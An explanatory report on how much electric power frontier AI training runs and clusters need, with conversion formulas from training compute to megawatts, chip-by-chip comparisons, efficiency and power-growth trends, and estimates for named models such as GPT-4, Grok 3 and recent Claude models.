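# Power requirements of gigawatt-scale frontier AI training clusters

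## What a training cluster's power figure measures

A training run is the continuous computation that produces one AI model. For frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, a run occupies a cluster for weeks or months. A cluster is a set of thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips, networked closely enough to work on one model together. Developers, utilities and journalists usually give a cluster's size as electric power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW; 1 GW is 1,000 MW). SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and data center industries, likewise classes data centers by the maximum power of their computing equipment, and data center landlords rent out space by the kilowatt. But a figure in megawatts can refer to several quantities, which can differ by a factor of two for the same chips.

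### What happens in a training run

A new model starts with random values for its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Training software feeds data through the model, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) puts recent frontier runs at around 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a simple arithmetic step. NVIDIA's H100 chip performs at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second in the 8-bit number format common in frontier training, according to *Methodology* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI computing. At that peak rate, one H100 would need about 1,600 years to complete such a run, and 100,000 of them would need about six days. In practice, 100,000 H100s would take about two to three weeks, because large runs typically achieve only 30 to 40%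 of the peak rate.

The chips have to combine their results throughout training. Usually, each chip computes corrections to the weights from its own slice of data, and all the chips exchange and combine their corrections before the next step begins. *EasyRider* (2026), a study of the resulting power swings, describes clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips working in lockstep this way. NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications* warns data center designers that one failed server stops the job on all the others. Fast exchange needs short, high-capacity links, so developers have generally put the chips in one place, which also concentrates the demand for power there.

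A power figure for "training" may also depend on whether it covers pretraining alone or reinforcement learning (RL) as well. In pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Until recently this took most of the computation, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI). In RL, which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the work in RL is therefore inference, the same text generation the model does when it answers a user's question. EPRI notes that RL may use different hardware from pretraining, which could make it easier to spread over several locations.

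### Power, energy and the size of a gigawatt

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over a period. A cluster that draws a steady 100 MW for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours of energy. One that draws 200 MW for 50 days uses the same amount but needs a power supply twice as large. Either run would use as much electricity as about 23,000 average US households do in a year, based on the 10,500 kilowatt-hours per household that EIA's *Energy use in homes* gives. Fuel use and emissions depend on the energy a run uses, but the power it draws determines whether a given site can host it.

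A typical nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW, according to Mueller's *How Much Power Does A Nuclear Reactor Produce?* (2021), written for the US Department of Energy. The average American home uses 1.2 kilowatts (kW), based on EIA data, so 1 GW matches the average use of roughly 830,000 homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) rounds this up to a million. Seattle also uses 1 GW on average, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which divides the city's yearly consumption by the hours in a year.

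The comparisons with homes and cities use average consumption, while the figure for a data center is usually its maximum. A 1 GW campus at full load draws as much power as Seattle does on average, but well below the city's peak, which Ostrovsky puts at about 1.7 GW.

### From one chip to a whole site

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts (W) and its standard eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kW. The server also contains two ordinary processors, memory, storage drives and network cards, so its maximum works out to 1,275 W per H100, over 80% more than the chip's own rating. *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) estimates that equipment outside the servers, such as network switches, optical transceivers and storage machines, adds about another 10%.

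A site's IT power is the power capacity its computing equipment needs, which includes everything counted so far. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and the losses in electrical equipment. The ratio of facility power to IT power is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which would be 1.0 at a site with no overhead. EPRI gives PUEs of typically under 1.3 for the AI data centers of the largest cloud companies and 1.1 for Google, so overhead adds roughly 10 to 30% to IT power. The figures for 100,000 H100s are as follows.

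| Level | Per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 W | 70 MW |
| Chip with its share of the server | 1,275 W | 128 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | about 1,400 W | about 140 MW |
| Whole site (facility power) at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.3 | about 1,540 to 1,820 W | about 154 to 182 MW |

The usual round figure is 150 MW per 100,000 H100s, but different sources use it for different rows of the table. Patel and Nishball give about 150 MW as the IT power. EPRI defines power demand as the peak for the whole data center, including cooling, and gives 150 MW for the Memphis site where the AI company xAI installed its first 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes a formula that multiplies the chip rating by the number of chips, by 1.82 for the rest of the hardware, and by PUE. With the 2023 average PUE of 1.14 that Epoch cites for AI data centers, the result is 145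 MW for the whole facility. This is below the table's last row because the factor of 1.82 is based only on the server's specification.

An energy total can help show which row an author means. Patel and Nishball also estimate that their cluster would use 1.59 terawatt-hours in a year. That is an average of 181 MW, which is more than the 150 MW they give for the cluster's power. Their energy figure evidently includes cooling and losses, and they assume that the cluster runs at nearly full power all year.

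Newer hardware has the same layers in slightly different proportions. For systems built on NVIDIA's GB200, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' own power by 1.53 to account for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling and losses. The combined multiplier is 2.44, so the chips use about 41% of the site's power.

PUE also comes in two versions. Companies normally report a ratio of energy over a year, and Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. Sizing a grid connection requires the ratio of capacities at the most demanding moment, which Epoch AI calls peak PUE. It is higher because cooling equipment draws the most power on hot days. Without specific evidence about a site, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The boundary of IT equipment is also somewhat arbitrary. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated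 H100 Node Power Models*, point out that the fans inside an NVIDIA server only cool it, but count as IT load because the meter sits outside the server.

One site can thus have two correct power figures that differ by 20 to 40%. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which dates from a year later, lists the campus at 824 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, that corresponds to 990 to 1,150 MW of facility power, so the forecast was about right, and the lower figure does not mean that construction was behind schedule. Across the 96 sites in its database, Epoch AI counts 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, which is 30% more.

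The error in an outside estimate of a single campus's power can be as large as the gap between its IT power and facility power. When Epoch does not know the number of chips at a site, it often infers IT power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It estimates that about 80% of its IT power figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

### Capacity and actual draw

The table above adds up ratings, the most that the equipment should draw. Servers draw less in real training. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured the power draw of a server with eight H100s while it trained an image classifier and a language model. The highest reading was 8.4 kW, 18% below the rated 10.2 kW, even with the chips close to fully busy. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) combined those readings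 with benchmark results from groups of servers and found that even heavy workloads averaged no more than 76% of the rating. These jobs were small by frontier standards, so applying the percentage to a cluster of 100,000 chips is an extrapolation, but a separate estimate cited by EPRI is similar, at an average of around 70% of rated capacity for AI servers.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) estimates a whole site's power from measured draw instead of ratings. It uses a maximum of 8.5 kW and an average of 7.3 kW for a server with eight H100s. For 100,000 chips, or 12,500 servers, that gives 106 MW of IT power at the peak and 91 MW on average. Adding cooling to the peak, using a PUE that the site exceeds in only 1% of hours, and a 5% margin gives a design load of about 131 MW. A correct power figure for the same 100,000 chips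 can therefore be anywhere from 91 MW (average draw of the servers) to about 180 MW (rated power of the whole facility), depending on its purpose.

Whole sites also draw less power than their capacity. Epoch AI puts their average consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity and attributes the gap to idle time and maintenance. It is unclear how much this gap overlaps with the shortfall measured on busy servers, and multiplying the two discounts would probably count part of it twice.

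Headline figures nonetheless tend to give the peak because grid planners use it. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that planners size transmission lines and power plants for a new customer from its expected peak and its ratio of peak to average. The average also depends on the interval over which it is measured. A training run's demand is nearly flat over hours or days, but it can change sharply within a second. When all the chips pause together at the end of a training step, a large cluster may shed 80 to 95% of its load in a fraction of a second, according to *EasyRider*, and this recurs every few seconds. An hourly average doesn't show these swings, but the site's electrical equipment has to absorb them.

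### Run, cluster, campus and fleet

The power of a training run, a cluster, a campus and a developer's whole fleet can differ widely, though news reports often treat them as one thing. Suppose a developer can use three campuses of 1 GW each. One of them holds two clusters, of 600 MW and 400 MW, and the developer trains its next model on the larger. The fleet is 3 GW, the campus 1 GW and the cluster 600 MW. If the run's draw averages 75% of the cluster's capacity, it uses about 450 MW. A headline about the developer's "3 GW for AI" would be accurate, but that figure is nearly seven times the run's power.

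Data center campuses are loosely defined. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 km apart, and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings need not be networked together, and the owner may divide them among several users. A single cluster can also span several buildings. In mid-2024, according to Patel and Nishball, no single data center building had room for a new 150 MW installation, so "a 100,000-GPU cluster" generally meant a campus.

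Campuses also grow, so it is risky to infer a past run's power from a site's present size. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s at Memphis, when the site's peak capacity was around 150 MW. The company then doubled the site to 200,000 chips and about 300 MW. Using the later figure for Grok 3 would overstate the run's power by a factor of two. For the next model, Grok 4, EPRI could not establish how many of the chips were online during training.

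A developer's fleet is all the computing hardware it owns or rents, and most of it is used for work other than the final training run. Some of that work is answering users' queries around the clock. The rest includes running experiments and training models that are never released, and Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computation for this research as for the final training run. Developers can also spread one run over several campuses, in which case it may draw more power than any one of them could supply.

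## Converting a training compute target into megawatts

The power that a training run needs follows from its training compute, the total number of FLOP it takes. Dividing that total by the run's length gives the rate at which the cluster must compute. The rate determines how many chips the developer needs, and each chip adds a known amount of facility power. The calculation has three steps:

Required peak FLOP/s = training compute ÷ (duration in seconds × utilisation)

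Number of chips = required peak FLOP/s ÷ peak FLOP/s of one chip

Facility power = number of chips × facility watts per chip

Utilisation appears in the first step because chips do useful work at only a fraction of their peak rate. At 30% utilisation, a cluster's peak rate must be more than three times the average rate the run requires.

The three steps also combine into one:

Facility power = training compute ÷ (duration × utilisation × energy efficiency)

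Energy efficiency here means a chip's peak FLOP/s divided by the facility watts it needs. A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/s per watt equals FLOP per joule. This version of the calculation doesn't require the number of chips, because many small chips and a few large ones with the same efficiency and total peak FLOP/s need the same power.

### What each term means and its present value

A standard rule of thumb is that pretraining takes six FLOP per active parameter per token. Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments it processes. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights, the active parameters, for any one token. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP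 in total. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this count includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

Developers can partly choose how long a training run lasts. Many recent frontier runs lasted around 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and halving the duration doubles the power required.

Utilisation in individual pretraining runs can fall well outside the usual 30 to 40%. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* reports values from 17 to 55% in Epoch's database of notable models, and Epoch estimates about 34% for GPT-4. Chips fall short of full utilisation mainly because they wait for data from memory or from other chips. If the duration in the formula is calendar time, stoppages after hardware failures lower utilisation too. EPRI found no clear trend in utilisation over the years. Better software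 can raise utilisation, but larger clusters have more communication to slow them down.

Waiting chips and busy memory still use electricity, so low utilisation increases the number of chips a run needs by proportionally much more than it reduces the power of each chip. Multiplying a cluster's power by its utilisation would therefore underestimate how much power it uses.

A chip's peak rate depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter formats are less precise but faster. On most chips, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak rate at the same power. Vendors also quote "sparse" rates, which count operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Calculations for training normally use the lower, "dense" rate.

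The last term, facility watts per chip, can be based on rated power, which gives the capacity the run needs, or on measured power, which gives its typical draw. Epoch AI converts measured power to rated power for Google's TPU v5p, an older training chip. A four-chip server draws 2,176 W on average, or 544 W per chip. Epoch multiplies this by 1.3 to convert average power to rated power, by 1.1 for equipment outside the servers, and by 1.35 for cooling and losses. The result is 1,050 W of facility capacity per chip, nearly twice the measured average.

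### Epoch AI's 10 GW example

The longest public worked example comes from the same Epoch AI study, which examines whether one 10 GW training run could use many separate sites. Setting aside the network such a run would need, the power calculation applies equally to a single site.

The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and it trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. At six FLOP per active parameter per token, training takes 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP, which Epoch rounds to 5 × 10^28. The run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilisation, so the required peak rate is 5 × 10^28 ÷ (8.64 million × 0.3), or about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

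The hardware is NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. Each rack has a peak dense 8-bit throughput of 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 5 × 10^15 per GPU, and a rated power of 132 kW. Adding 10% for other computing equipment and multiplying by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.35 gives 196 kW of facility power per rack, or about 2.7 kW per GPU.

Epoch calculates the compute from the power. At 196 kW per rack, 10 GW would power about 51,000 racks, which hold 3.7 million GPUs with a combined peak of 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. In 100 days at 30% utilisation, they would complete 4.8 × 10^28 FLOP. A run of exactly 5 × 10^28 FLOP would need about 53,600 racks and 10.5 GW, so the published figures agree to within about 5%.

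The overheads add similar uncertainty. Epoch AI's breakdown of GB200 power uses slightly higher overheads, which give 211 kW per rack and 11.3 GW for the run of exactly 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

### The same calculation for 10^26 FLOP

A run of 10^26 FLOP is 500 times smaller. Epoch AI did not publish a power figure for it, but one can be calculated by assuming the same hardware, duration and utilisation. The required peak rate is 3.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which takes about 7,700 GPUs in 107 racks. At 2.7 kW per GPU, the facility needs 21 MW. Training in a 16-bit format halves each GPU's peak rate, so the run would need about 42 MW.

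These power requirements are small compared with those of the sites that developers are building. A 1 GW site full of GB200 racks could complete the 8-bit run in about two days, if utilisation did not fall at that scale. An outsider who knows only that a model was trained with 10^26 FLOP therefore can't infer much about the cluster's power without also knowing how long training took. On GB200s, the 8-bit run could have needed 21 MW for 100 days or 210 MW for ten.

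### How far utilisation, format and chip generation move the answer

Power is inversely proportional to utilisation. Across the 17 to 55% utilisation that Epoch AI has observed, the 21 MW run would need between 37 and 11 MW. At the usual 30 to 40%, it would need between 21 and 16 MW. EPRI points out that utilisation can't exceed 100%, so developers starting at 40% could improve it by a factor of 2.5 at most.

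The choice of chip and number format has a larger effect. NVIDIA now ships Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, in racks of 72 GPUs. It rates each Rubin GPU at 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit training, 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit and 35 × 10^15 in 4-bit. NVIDIA also says a 100 MW site can hold 40,000 of these GPUs, or 2.5 kW each.

That power figure looks low. An eight-GPU Rubin server draws roughly 24 kW, according to *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from the server vendor 2CRSi. That is 3 kW per GPU before cooling and external networking, or about 4.5 kW with the overheads from the 10 GW example. AgentWiki, an unofficial reference site, lists the GPU alone at about 1.8 kW or 2.3 kW, depending on its power mode. NVIDIA's count of 40,000 applies to a site with a feature called MaxLPS, which the product page does not define. NVIDIA probably assumes that the GPUs run well below their maximum ratings.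 The table below includes both values.

Each entry is the facility power needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation. The H100 row uses a round figure of 1.5 kW per chip. The 4-bit entry for the GB200 relies on a Tom's Hardware report that Rubin's 4-bit training rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's.

| Chip | Facility power per chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.5 kW | 58 MW | 29 MW | not supported |
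| GB200 | 2.7 kW | 42 MW | 21 MW | 11 MW |
| Rubin, from NVIDIA's 100 MW site | 2.5 kW | 24 MW | 5.5 MW | 2.8 MW |
| Rubin, from the server's power | 4.5 kW | 43 MW | 9.8 MW | 4.9 MW |

The same training compute can thus require 58 MW or less than 3 MW. The gap is usually smaller in practice, because 4-bit training at full speed is more a limit than a practical option. Still, a forecast that ignores the number format can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

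The format also matters more on Rubin than on older chips. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit doubles the peak rate of the H100 and GB200 but more than quadruples Rubin's. A developer that still trained in 16-bit would gain at most 43% in power from replacing GB200s with Rubin, and nothing if the higher estimate of Rubin's power is right. In 8-bit, Rubin cuts the power by between a half and three quarters. NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train a large mixture-of-experts model in a month with a quarter as many GPUs as the GB200. The fourfold reduction is slightly larger than the 3.5-fold increase in peak rates would give, so NVIDIA seems to assume somewhat higher utilisation as well.

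Google's Ironwood TPU comes in pods of 9,216 chips with a combined 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units*, or 4.6 × 10^15 per chip. XPU.pub puts Ironwood's power and peak 8-bit rate at about the same as Blackwell's. The example run would therefore need roughly 20 MW on either chip. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* reports that the newer TPU 8t, which Google designed for training, has about twice Ironwood's performance per watt. The run would need about 10 MW on that chip.

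Comparing chips by peak rate alone or power draw alone can mislead about a site's power needs. Tom's Hardware notes that the TPU 8t has about a third of the 4-bit peak rate of Rubin or AMD's MI455X. That is no disadvantage for the site if the chip also draws a third as much power. EPRI lists 450 MW for the first 400,000 Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus, or 1.1 kW per chip. This is well under half the GB200's figure, but the Trainium2 would save power only if its peak rate were more than about 41% of the GB200's.

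### Trends in energy efficiency

Forecasts for future runs must assume an efficiency for chips that don't exist yet, and they usually extrapolate it from past gains in FLOP per joule. A 2023 study by Hobbhahn and colleagues, cited by EPRI, found that efficiency improved 26% a year across 47 GPUs from 2010 to 2023, with a confidence interval of 23 to 29%. The rate is higher for leading AI chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found a doubling about every two years, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a topic page with entries up to September 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year.

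The 26% estimate is based on more data. The 40% estimate, as EPRI reports it, is based on only nine chips and has a confidence interval of 30 to 60%. But those nine are the kind of chip that frontier developers buy, while the larger dataset includes many that they don't. After five years, hardware that improves by 26% a year is 3.2 times as efficient, so the same run would need 31% of its original power. At 40% a year, the hardware is 5.4 times as efficient and the run would need 19%.

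Individual chip generations do not settle which rate is right, because the rate varies between them. EPRI puts the B200, a Blackwell GPU, at 62% more efficient than the H100, which began shipping about two years earlier. That is a gain of 27% a year. Google's TPU v6 was 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e after little more than one year. The efficiency of computing in general improved by about 55% a year from 1950 to 2000 and has improved by about 30% a year since then. A study that EPRI cites estimated that processors of the current type could become at least 50 times more efficient before reaching physical limits. A 50-fold improvement would take 15 years at 30% a year.

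Vendors can claim much larger efficiency gains, often because their figures are for tasks other than training. NVIDIA has advertised the B200 as 25 times as efficient as the H100 for certain inference workloads. EPRI rejects that comparison for large training runs and compares the chips' peak rates instead, because developers optimise these runs heavily on either chip.

Shorter number formats add to the trend, but each switch gives a one-time gain. When EPRI published its forecast in August 2025, developers had trained most recent models in 16-bit formats, though DeepSeek and NVIDIA had already used 8-bit for at least part of their training. EPRI took 33% a year as its baseline, the average of 26% and 40%. It then considered a full doubling from 8-bit training over five years, which raises the rate to 52% a year. Once every developer has switched, growth would return to the baseline unless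 another format follows.

The full doubling is also an upper limit. Lower precision can make training less effective, and EPRI warns that utilisation may fall. In practice a run mixes formats, because some operations need more precision than others. ServeTheHome notes that the TPU 8t's headline rate is for 4-bit numbers, which not every function can use. Suppose 80% of a run's operations move from 8-bit to 4-bit and take half as long, while the rest are unchanged. The run then takes 60% of its former time, which makes it 1.67 times as fast instead of twice as fast. On Rubin, a small share of 16-bit work causes a larger slowdown. If 10% of the operations stay in 16-bit and the rest run in 8-bit, the effective peak rate falls from 17.5 to about 13 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

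Much of the recent progress in efficiency, including Rubin's, comes from designing chips to favour short number formats. At NVIDIA's figure of 2.5 kW per GPU, Rubin's 8-bit efficiency is 3.8 times the GB200's, after roughly two years. Its 16-bit efficiency is only 1.7 times as high, a gain of about 32% a year, which is close to the long-run trend. Extrapolating the 8-bit gain would assume that the same kind of design change could recur every two years.

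### Why reinforcement learning needs a different utilisation figure

The usual 30 to 40% utilization comes from pretraining, where the text already exists. A chip can read a weight from memory once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic circuits stay fairly busy. In RL, the model has to generate its attempts before the software can score them. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so the chip must read the active weights from memory again for every token.

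NVIDIA specifies a memory speed of 19.2 × 10^12 bytes per second for Rubin. In the time it takes to read one byte, the chip could perform about 900 operations at its 8-bit peak. An 8-bit weight occupies one byte, and using it for one token takes two operations, a multiplication and an addition. A chip generating one text at a time would therefore run at about 0.2% of its peak rate.

Developers avoid most of this loss by generating many texts at once, so that each time the chip reads a weight, it uses it for all of them. By the same arithmetic, 100 simultaneous texts would allow at most 22% utilisation, and full utilisation would take about 450. Actual utilisation is lower because the chip must also read each text's stored context separately, and that context grows with the text. In its latest chips, Google gave the TPU 8i, designed for inference, more memory stacks than the TPU 8t, designed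 for training. ServeTheHome explains that inference needs more memory bandwidth per unit of computation.

RL has other delays too. Some attempts take much longer than others, and chips can sit idle while the last ones finish. Grading may add to the delay when it involves running programs on ordinary processors. Developers can reduce the waiting by starting new attempts early, but then some attempts come from a slightly outdated version of the model.

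When a run combines text generation with ordinary training, its overall utilisation is the average of the two rates, weighted by time. Suppose half of a run's 10^26 FLOP go into generating text at 10% utilisation and the other half into ordinary training at 30%. Generation takes three times as long per FLOP, so overall utilisation is 15%. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs 42 MW of GB200 capacity, compared with 21 MW if the whole run achieved 30%. The 10% is only an illustration, since public figures on utilisation in frontier RL are scarce.

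A chip that is waiting for memory probably draws less power than one whose arithmetic circuits are busy, so the run's energy use might not double along with its capacity. The 21 MW estimate for 10^26 FLOP is still likely too low for a recent Claude model trained over 100 days on this hardware, because Anthropic's count includes RL. Epoch AI's 10 GW example has the same limitation because it assumes pure pretraining, although Epoch expects much of such a cluster's computation to go into RL and generating training data.

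### The formula as a growth rate

The formula also works for rates of change. If training compute, duration and efficiency each grow by a steady factor every year, then power grows by

compute growth ÷ (duration growth × efficiency growth)

Utilisation would belong in the denominator as well, but without a clear trend its growth factor is 1. This version needs no figures for any particular chip or run. Epoch AI and EPRI use it for their forecast of training power. In EPRI's example, compute grows 4 times a year, durations grow by 26% and efficiency by 40%:

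4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

Power then more than doubles every year even though chips keep improving. The result depends most on compute growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026, puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020, which would make power grow 2.83 times a year. If compute grows 4 times a year instead, power grows 2.52 times a year with the slower efficiency trend of 26% and 2.09 times with EPRI's 52%. Over five years, annual growth of 2.09 times compounds to a factor of 40, and 2.83 times to a factor of 182.

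Part of the uncertainty comes from combining trends measured on different sets of models. For example, the 26% growth in duration is for notable models since 2010, whose compute grew by a factor of 4.6 a year, not 4. EPRI acknowledges that the datasets don't match exactly.

A more serious problem is that the three rates affect each other. A longer run performs more computation on the same cluster, so if durations stop growing, compute may grow more slowly too. The formula predicts a faster rise in power instead if compute growth is held fixed. More efficient chips may lead a developer to train a larger model on the same power supply rather than use less power. If a developer can't obtain any more power, the formula implies that compute can still grow by a factor of 1.26 × 1.4, or 1.76, a year.

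## How much power the largest training runs have used so far

Epoch AI has estimated the training power of several hundred AI models, going back to 2011. The largest estimate is 110 MW for xAI's Grok 3, which came out in February 2025. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, released two years earlier, is 19 MW. There are no comparable public figures for the strongest models of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

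### Estimates for named runs

The table gives Epoch's estimates, except for DeepSeek-V3, whose entries follow from the chip count, model size and token count that DeepSeek published. The last column shows whether the developer disclosed how many chips it used, which matters most for the accuracy of the power figure.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Power | Chip count disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
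| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 4.8 MW | no |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.0 MW | yes |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 19 MW | no |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 18 MW | no |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 22 MW | yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 3 MW | yes |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 110 MW | for the site |
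| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 5.2 × 10^25 | 43 MW | yes |

None of these figures was measured with a meter. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, so 22 MW is about 1,340 W per chip, only 5% more than the rated power of an H100 and its share of the server. At the 1,540 to 1,820 W per chip calculated earlier for a whole facility, a site built for the run would need 25 to 30 MW. The average draw was probably below 22 MW, because busy H100 servers average no more than about 76% of their rated power.

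OpenAI has never disclosed how many chips it used to train GPT-4, but outside estimates usually assume 25,000 A100s, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100. Epoch's figure of 19 MW works out to 760 W for each of those chips. NVIDIA rates a standard eight-A100 server at 6.5 kW, so 25,000 chips would draw about 20 MW at that rating, or about 22 MW with 10% added for cooling and losses. Both 19 and 22 MW are reasonable figures for GPT-4 if the assumed chip count is right.

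Grok 3's training run probably needed between 110 and 150 MW of capacity. At Llama 3.1's 1,340 W per chip, 110 MW would power about 82,000 H100s, fewer than the 100,000 that xAI had installed at Memphis. EPRI's figure of 150 MW is for the whole site with all 100,000 chips.

The range for Grok 4, released in July 2025, is even wider. xAI said it used its 200,000-chip cluster for the model's reinforcement learning (RL), but did not say how many of the chips ran at once. The run could have needed anywhere from about as much power as Grok 3 to the site's full 300 MW.

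DeepSeek-V3's training run needed only about 3 MW, based on 1.5 kW of facility power for each of its 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Pretraining took roughly 54 days. The run needed less power than GPT-3's, although it took more than ten times as much computation.

PaLM, a Google model, also used far more computation than GPT-3 on less than half the power. Conversely, training DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero in 2017 took only 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP but drew an estimated 2.7 MW, more than training PaLM did five years later, because DeepMind ran thousands of chips for a short time. An image model that Google published five months before AlphaZero used nearly eight times as much computation on about 29 kW.

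### How fast run power has grown

Published growth rates for training power are close together. Epoch AI's trend for frontier models is growth by a factor of 2.1 a year over about 15 years, based on models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they appeared. A white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI gives a factor of 2.2 a year for the five largest models at any time between 2018 and 2025. When the paper came out in August 2025, Epoch AI put the largest runs at over 100 MW.

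The third rate is for AI supercomputers, whatever they are used for. The power needs of the leading machines doubled every year between 2019 and early 2025. The data cover about 500 machines, which together hold perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. In March 2025 the most powerful was xAI's 300 MW cluster in Memphis. Computing performance grew faster than power, by 2.5 times a year, so performance per watt improved by about 25% a year. That is close to the slower of the two efficiency trends in the previous section.

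A training run within one cluster can't use more power than the cluster can supply, so power trends for the largest runs and the largest clusters should stay close as long as developers devote their largest clusters to single runs. The trends would diverge if developers divided clusters among several jobs or spread runs over several sites. The capacity of the largest data center has grown faster, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI.

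Over five years, power use would grow 32-fold at 2.0 times a year and 52-fold at 2.2 times a year. The difference is substantial for planning power plants, but the data are too sparse to say which rate is better. The choice of models matters more than the choice between the published trends. Power grew 1.9 times a year from GPT-3 to Grok 3, but 2.5 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3. From GPT-4 to Llama 4 Behemoth, which came two months after Grok 3, it grew only 1.5 times a year. A trend fitted to dozens of models is steadier than these two-model comparisons, but its most recent part still depends heavily on one xAI run.

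Most of the growth has come from using more chips. Epoch AI finds that power per chip has risen by only a few percent a year over the whole period. The increase has been larger in recent chip generations. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the number of chips grew by a factor of about 3.3 and power per chip grew by a factor of about 1.8.

Because the trends cover only the top ten models by compute, they can also leave out short, high-power runs like AlphaZero's, as well as models that took little compute to train but were among the most capable of their time. Until recently, leaving out such capable models seemed a minor issue, because outsiders generally assumed that the most capable models were also among the largest runs.

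### Anthropic's statement on training compute

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt that assumption on 4 December 2026, when he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media that day and said that many of the models took considerably less. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's explanation is that algorithms have improved so quickly that training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities.

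The 10^26 figure is a legal threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use to define frontier models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Anthropic had argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold to 10^25, and the disclosure supports its case. The statement places most of the models below 10^26 but doesn't show how far below it any one of them is.

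A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days at 30% utilisation needs 21 MW on GB200s in an 8-bit format, or 58 MW on H100s in a 16-bit format, according to the formula in the previous section. The true requirement is probably higher because the FLOP count includes RL, as in the earlier example where generating text doubled the GB200 figure to 42 MW.

These figures are far below the trend. Growth of 2.2 times a year would reach about 340 MW by November 2026 starting from GPT-4's 19 MW, or about 430 MW starting from Grok 3's 110 MW. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need that much power only if it lasted five or six days on the GB200s or about two weeks on the H100s. That is possible on a large cluster, but much shorter than the usual 100 days or so.

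The disclosure weakens the common view that a developer has to keep up with Epoch's trend in training compute to build a frontier model. More than a year after Grok 3 appeared, Anthropic evidently released frontier models that took less than a third of Grok 3's training compute. Epoch's trend line is unchanged, because its series of frontier models contains no Claude models. The largest runs may also still be growing, since another developer may have used several times as much compute as Anthropic.

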